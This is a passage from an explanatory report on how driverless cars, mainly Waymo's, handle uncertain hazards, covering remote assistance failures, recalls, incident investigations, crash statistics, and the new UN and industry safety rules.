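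- Every company stated that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

Waymo's overseas remote agents are in the Philippines and its US agents are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and is preparing a bill to regulate them.

The most important missing figure is how often cars request help, because without it nobody outside the companies can tell how much the cars' safety depends on people. Waymo's published figures allow only a very rough estimate. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every 3 miles (5 km) of driving. The true number is presumably far lower, since a centre staffed for its average load would have no spare capacity.

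The differences in delay are probably less serious than Markey's office suggests. The office cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A person needs seconds to understand a scene, so an extra tenth of a second adds little. It would matter more for a Tesla agent who is steering the car remotely.

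Several companies told Markey that a car that cannot reach an agent in time will usually pull over. This is a sensible fallback for one car with a weak signal but harder to rely on when many cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But a car might still request confirmation of its choice from a remote agent, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was much smaller.

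The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo acknowledges that the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. It paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo has not published how many cars stalled or for how long.

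Bryant Walker Smith, a Stanford-affiliated legal scholar, wrote the post *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo explained the event, and later added the company's explanation. The post describes cars that appeared to have stopped in junctions and active lanes, some of them blocking other Waymo cars. Smith considered three possible causes: lost mobile communications, software that rejected everything the agents suggested, and a poor system for managing more requests than the agents could handle. Waymo's account best fits the third.

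A small excess of requests is enough to create long delays. If 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If a blackout produces 200 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. These figures are invented. In practice, a stalled car stops reaching new signals, which would reduce the number of requests, but it may also block cars behind it that then need help.

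Remote assistance is economical because cars normally need it at different times. One unfamiliar situation can remove that advantage, because every car in the fleet runs the same software and has the same gaps in its training. If the uncertainty threshold makes one car ask for help at a dark traffic signal, it will make hundreds ask on the evening of a widespread power cut. Heavy snow, a city-wide costume parade or a software update that makes a common object look unfamiliar could have a similar effect.

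Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests to remote assistants in the next blackout by making the cars less cautious, but it won't help with a different kind of event. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants and failed communications. A more general solution would be to give each car a safe default that doesn't depend on an assistant's answer, such as parking out of the way after a set wait.

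### The school bus in Austin

A prompt answer does not help if it is wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider.

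An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary, gives the following sequence:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
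4. Another vehicle passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. A month earlier, Waymo had notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars, after an investigation into its cars passing school buses.

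The car's first response was correct, and asking for help made the outcome worse. Waymo's software could have rejected the advice but did not. Markey's office treats the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice, and asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence was to blame. Neither is an obvious explanation, because the agent was in the United States, where the median delay is 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still in front of a bus whose signals stayed on. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer.

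The software could treat an agent's answer as evidence instead of as a verdict. Suppose it estimates a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. After a "No" they become

9 × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.09

which is a probability of about 8%. That is still far too high for a car to drive past a bus that may be loading children. A "No" from a second agent, judging independently, would reduce it to about 0.1%. The second agent might make the same mistake if the images are misleading, so the true reduction could be smaller.

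A wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait a little longer, while a wrong "No" could lead it to hit a child. A careful design would therefore let a single answer make the car more cautious but require stronger evidence to make it less cautious. For the white shape, "that's a person" should be enough to keep the car stopped, but "that's just a cloth" should not be enough to send it through at speed.

However, a rule that sent every "No" to a second agent would add to the workload and could lengthen the queue in the next blackout, because the same people are needed both to check answers and to give them on time.

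### Stopping safely without anyone's help

When neither a driver nor a remote assistant is available, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot be completed. This could include a car stopped in a motorway lane, which would hardly meet the stricter definition BSI had published five months earlier, under which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised".

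A car that stops short of the white shape is responding to a hazard, and it can drive on if the wind carries the cloth away. It needs to reach a minimal risk condition only if it cannot continue the trip, perhaps because the shape stays in the lane and no remote assistant replies.

The car has several places to stop, and each suits a different kind of problem.

| Where the car stops | Advantage | Risk |
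|---|---|---|
| In its own lane | Possible almost anywhere, with little steering | Traffic behind may hit it or get stuck |
| At the roadside or on the shoulder | Leaves most of the road clear | The car has to cross other lanes, and cyclists or pedestrians may be at the edge |
| At the next exit or parking space | Clears the road completely | The car has to keep driving while something is wrong |

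Pulling over is usually better than stopping in lane if the sensors work and only one object is unfamiliar. If perception itself has failed, stopping in lane may be less dangerous, because changing lanes relies on the faulty system. Even a car with working sensors can crash while pulling over, as a Waymo car did in Phoenix when it hit a utility pole.

The danger of stopping in lane depends mostly on the speed of other traffic and how far ahead drivers can see. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but about 113 metres from 110 km/h. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 metres away, the slower driver can easily stop in time, but the faster one will hit it unless another lane is free. The stopped car is also a hazard if it blocks a fire engine or a junction where the lights have failed.

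Smith argues that the official definition needs a minimum standard for this reason. A car that continues safely or reaches a genuine minimal risk condition while it waits for an agent should count as Level 4. If it merely pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description, because the car depends on a person to resolve the situation.

### What the rules require

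The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted new rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each country must write into its own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, which will let countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

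Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both versions rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and monitor their cars on the road, according to UN News (2026). The draft global regulation sets no numerical performance requirements and does not mandate any particular technology, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore use a measure of epistemic uncertainty as part of its evidence, but does not have to.

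For cars that depend on a human fallback, the new rules require the system to check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must stop by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The UN text calls the result a "mitigated risk condition" and does not specify where the car should stop. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Possible locations include the lane, the shoulder, a motorway exit and the nearest parking space.

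China's new mandatory standard is more specific. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car whose driver does not take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Level 4 cars face similar requirements, and cars at both levels must switch on their hazard lights. The standard will apply to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later.

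The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Sidley notes that the UN's global regulation does not change US law by itself. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Markey's office also found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides how many agents to employ and how long a car may wait for one.

The UN rules also leave a gap in what manufacturers must report to regulators. Manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. But SAE International's working paper *ADS* (2026) observed in April that the text did not require a report when a car stopped in an unsafe place, and did not define "unsafe place". Under that wording, a robotaxi that made a controlled stop in the middle of a dark junction could count as a success.

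## What incidents and recalls on public roads show

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software must report it to NHTSA, along with the events that revealed it and the planned remedy. These filings are the best public record of how automated cars respond to hazards outside staged tests. Waymo owns its cars, so it usually carries out a recall by updating their software or limiting where they drive.

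### Which step failed

A cautious response can fail at several steps. The software may miss a hazard, misjudge it, or judge it correctly but respond badly. A remote assistant may also give wrong or late advice.

| Step that failed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Detecting the hazard | Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 |
| Judging it | Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian in 2018; Waymo's gave a utility pole a low damage score in 2024 |
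| Responding to it | A Waymo car slowed for floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, then drove in |
| Getting help | A remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin; requests for help piled up in the San Francisco blackout |

The sorting is approximate, since Uber's software also delayed its braking. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that another misjudgement led to an earlier Waymo recall, in which the software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. Some filings contain too little detail to sort. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, and lists the cause only as "NR".

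Engineers know about closure signs, poles, floods and school buses, and an uncertainty score that rises for unfamiliar objects might have stayed low for most of them. These incidents do not show that the cars handle unfamiliar objects well, because cars meet common hazards more often and so have more incidents with them.

Most of the public detail concerns Waymo, which has the largest fleet. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) mentions two opposite cases from other companies. NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, an Uber partner, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas, and referred to "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability". In Wuhan, China, a malfunction left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stationary in traffic.

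### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Traffic Technology Today reports that the flood then swept the car into a creek.

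NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes a software defect that may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The car did part of what the proposal for cautious driving recommends, because it slowed for something that was only possibly dangerous. But slowing helps less with water than with a person in a sheet. A slower collision is likely to injure a person less severely, while water that can carry a car away is still dangerous at low speed. Slowing also gives the software more time to examine the water, but this helps only if the car stops when it still cannot confirm that the road is passable.

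The braking threshold worked out earlier also supports stopping. If losing control in a flood is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance of impassable water is above about 1%. Waymo left the "cause" field of the form blank and did not explain why the defect affected only faster roads. Stopping is riskier on those roads because of the traffic behind, so the software may have been designed to avoid it, but this is a guess.

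### Closed freeway lanes

The longest series of failures involves motorway lanes closed for construction. The dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and three news articles: *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (KQED).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
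|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and resumes freeway driving on 25 June |
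| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo makes a further update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off lanes near Burlingame, California |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

On 17 November Waymo paused freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Two days later it filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes, and at the end of the month it was still working on the final remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

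#### Why the cars entered

The Phoenix incidents were detection failures, since Waymo reported that its cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it said its cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" tended to give priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars had detected the closure. If the software had recognised the cones but given priority to avoiding another hazard, a better measure of epistemic uncertainty would not have kept the car out of the construction zone.

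It might not have helped with detection either. Cones are common enough that Waymo's public labelling scheme has a class for them, so each one probably looks familiar. Their arrangement across the road may have been less familiar, but a novelty score for single objects would not measure that. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that a rider in one of the cars told CBS News the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

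All seven entries are from one metropolitan area on one day. As in the San Francisco blackout, cars running the same software had the same problem around the same time.

#### A remedy that acts on "may be"

The June remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it "may be" in one. No other public filing described here comes as close to making uncertainty a reason to slow down. But the car slows for a possible construction zone, which is a category it already knows, and Waymo does not mention any measure of unfamiliarity. Slowing when the car may already be in a closed lane also protects the workers there but does not keep the car out.

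The remedy was not enough to prevent the eleven incidents in October and November. It may still have reduced how often the cars entered closed lanes, but Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars met and avoided before and after the update. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, told KQED that the "recurring incursions" into zones with workers present made the cars an imminent hazard. The bar will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

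#### The police traffic break

The department also cited an incident in which a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example so that a crew can remove debris ahead. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers.

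Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before meeting one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car, as supporters of cautious driving would want an autonomous vehicle to do. Of the freeway incidents, this is probably the one where a response to unfamiliarity would have helped most. However, the measure of unfamiliarity would have to cover movement, because a patrol car with its lights on is a familiar object and only the weaving was odd. The wheelchair user who moved backwards posed the same difficulty.

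### An officer the car could no longer detect

Waymo's other November recall concerned junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

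Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, which suggests that the software stopped applying an instruction once the officer was out of view. If so, it failed to retain earlier information, as Uber's software did when it discarded Herzberg's previous positions.

A novelty score for each image would not have detected this, because a junction with no visible officer looks normal. The software would have to treat the instruction as still in force, with decreasing certainty over time, until it detects the officer again or finds evidence that the officer has left.

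The school-bus recall of December 2025 also involved cars that stopped but could set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall's remedy had failed, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo had installed it.

### A child between stopped cars in Santa Monica

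At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The most detailed account is the preliminary one in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car:

1. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane.
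2. The girl got out of the last one and moved towards its front.
3. She crossed the road quickly through the gap between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it.
4. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, braked but hit her with its front right corner.

A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

The Suburban, a large SUV, stood between the girl and the approaching car. It probably hid her until she was almost in the car's path, although the NTSB has not reported when the sensors first detected her. That makes this case different from the white shape. A child outside a school is a familiar sight, and before she appeared the cameras would have recorded an ordinary line of vehicles. Several networks could have correctly agreed about every object in that image, so measuring their disagreement would have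 given no warning. Training them on more pictures of children would not have revealed the girl while she was hidden either.

A car can still allow for people it cannot detect by driving slowly enough to stop if someone steps out of any gap. With the half-second delay and hard braking of the running example, a car at 17 mph (27 km/h) needs about 8 metres to stop. To stop within 5 metres, it could travel at no more than about 12 mph (20 km/h).

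Few passengers would accept that speed beside every line of parked cars in a city, but it is much easier to justify outside a school in the morning. The car can get the time and place from a clock and a map, without measuring its own epistemic uncertainty. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the hour, the school and the other children nearby. The document also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's later account places the SUV in the queue.

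### What the filings leave out

No filing or investigation described here includes the car's internal uncertainty estimates. Without them, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether uncertainty stayed low when the Phoenix cars missed the closure signs, or whether it rose and the planner didn't respond. Fixing the first fault would require better perception or a better measure of uncertainty, while fixing the second would require changing the planner.

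The public record also omits the occasions when caution worked. A car that slows for a person in a strange costume and then drives on generates no crash report or recall. The filings are therefore compatible with very different failure rates. For example, 11 entries into closed freeway lanes by Waymo's cars in the autumn would be a failure rate of about 0.1% if the cars encountered 10,000 such lanes, but 50% if they encountered only 22.

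Incidents can show that a response failed, and sometimes at which step, but not how often the same response succeeded. Waymo could provide much of the missing information by publishing how often uncertainty makes its cars slow down, how often the cause turns out to be harmless, and what the measured uncertainty was in the seconds before each incident. Researchers could then test the argument for cautious driving directly.

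### What an 82% reduction leaves open

Crash rates take into account the miles driven safely as well as the crashes, and Waymo's are very low. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) says the company reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over 271 million driverless miles (436 million km), a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 at the human rate. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that the gap was even wider for pedestrians and cyclists.

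The independent study by Teoh and colleagues, which supplied the earlier figures on rear-end crashes, also found a lower overall crash rate for Waymo. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

However, the closed-lane incidents of the autumn caused no injuries, so they do not affect the 82% figure, which is based on injury crashes. Waymo's human benchmarks also cover only surface streets, not freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

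The average is even less useful for judging how the cars handle very rare encounters. Waymo reports that through March 2026 its cars had driven about 221 million miles (355 million km) and had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than expected at the human rate, or 47 fewer. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 50. Suppose that once in every 100 million km, a car meets a person its software cannot recognise. The fleet would have met three or four such people. Waymo's total would be the same whether the cars had seriously injured three of them or had stopped for all of them and the three crashes had other causes.

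The same figures do show that any situation in which Waymo's cars regularly cause serious injury must be very rare on the streets they use. If the cars met such a situation every million km, they would have met it about 355 times, and regularly failing to stop would have caused far more than three serious crashes. But at the four million miles a week that the fleet was driving in February 2026, it would still meet a situation that arises once in 100 million km about every 16 weeks, and a larger fleet would meet it more often.

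### Removing unfamiliarity instead

A developer can also try to reduce how often its cars encounter unfamiliar things, as Waymo does by collecting more data, simulating rare scenes and keeping its cars away from conditions they cannot handle.

#### Collecting and generating rare scenes

In 2025 Waymo released WOD-E2E, a public dataset of 4,021 driving clips totaling about 12 hours. Waymo chose situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. At that rate, a car would have to drive for at least 40,000 hours to record 12 hours of them. A large fleet can do that much driving far more quickly than a small company can.

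Waymo's World Model, announced in 2026, produces camera and laser data for scenes that no car has recorded. Waymo's engineers can use it to simulate encounters with the tumbleweed and the pedestrian in the T-rex costume mentioned earlier. They can repeat an encounter with a person in a sheet thousands of times, in rain or at dusk, without endangering anyone.

If the training works, the software recognises the person and can predict a step to the side, which caution alone does not allow. The training also causes no false alarms. But an engineer usually has to think of the scene, or a car has to record something like it, before anyone can generate variations. The generated sheet must also move like real fabric, or the network may learn from a mistake in the simulation.

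#### Why rare cases may never run out

Koopman, a safety engineer, has long argued that rare driving situations have a "heavy tail". There may be so many kinds, each so unlikely, that fixing how a fleet handles the ones it has met hardly reduces the number it will meet later.

Two hypothetical scenarios illustrate this. In both, a car meets a rare hazard once per million km, and engineers permanently fix how the cars handle each kind of hazard the fleet meets.

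| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of rare hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind appears | Every 10 million km | Every 100 billion km |
| Rare hazards met in 436 million km | Up to 436, about 44 of each kind | About 436, nearly all different |
| Share of the risk removed by fixing them | Almost all | About 0.4% |

Measuring uncertainty is more useful when there are many kinds of rare hazard, because the next one will almost certainly be new and the car needs a response that does not depend on having encountered it before. If there are only a few kinds, collecting data on them solves the problem and measuring uncertainty adds little.

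Real roads probably lie somewhere between the two. The table also treats every kind as separate, but a network trained on people in dinosaur suits may get better at recognising people in sheets. Experiments have to establish how far such training carries over, and the answer largely determines how much a car needs a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Engineers can also combine the two strategies by using uncertainty estimates to choose new training examples.

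#### Keeping cars away

Operating limits take effect faster than either. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo changed its weather controls and maps to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. It also withdrew from freeways to deal with closed freeway lanes. A company that sets such limits is responding cautiously to its own uncertainty, across its whole fleet at once.

This approach suits hazards that people can foresee. Forecasts warn of heavy rain, and road agencies plan most construction. It worked less well in November, when three cars entered coned-off lanes three days after an update meant to make such encounters less common. Nobody can map in advance where a person in a sheet will appear, and a restriction broad enough to prevent cars from ever meeting one would exclude every residential street.

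### Unknown hazards in the safety standards

Two industry standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, address hazards that engineers have not yet identified. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Madala and Do, compares the 2019 text of ISO 21448 with the 2020 text of UL 4600.

ISO 21448 concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera that works perfectly but feeds a network that cannot recognise a person in a sheet is an example. Electrical and electronic faults come under a separate standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas:

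| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to enlarge Area 1 and shrink Areas 2 and 3. Testing and data collection move scenarios out of Area 3 by making them known, and redesign or operating limits then make them less hazardous. Waymo's handling of floods on fast roads roughly followed this process, except that Waymo discovered the hazard on a public road.

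UL 4600 describes how to build a safety case, the structured argument that the new UN rules also rely on. It recommends feedback loops that track unknowns as they appear, so that engineers can change the design. Madala and Do point out that nobody can identify every unknown. The standards therefore put more weight on showing that unknowns are rare and that the company learns from those that occur.

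A company must drive about 300 million km without encountering a certain kind of hazard to establish with 95% confidence that the hazard occurs less than once in 100 million km. Waymo's fleet has driven farther than that, but the company has changed its software and operating areas along the way, so its earlier driving is weaker evidence about today's cars.

Madala and Do's main criticism is that people usually read "unknown" in these standards as unknown to the engineers, when a scenario can also be unknown to the vehicle or to a single network. Their examples include pedestrians wearing a type of clothing that is missing from the training data. They also describe a car that ignores a pedestrian detected only by its laser scanner because it gives priority to its cameras.

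A person in a sheet is an example of this problem. Google's engineers have known about odd costumes since at least 2015, so for them the scenario belongs in Area 2, but a network may still have learned nothing useful about it. An analysis that covered only what the engineers know could therefore miss the gap. Madala and Do use the term "known unknown" for cases where a monitor in the car detects that the network is uncertain about its input. The monitor does not detect confident errors, and engineers may learn of them only after an incident.
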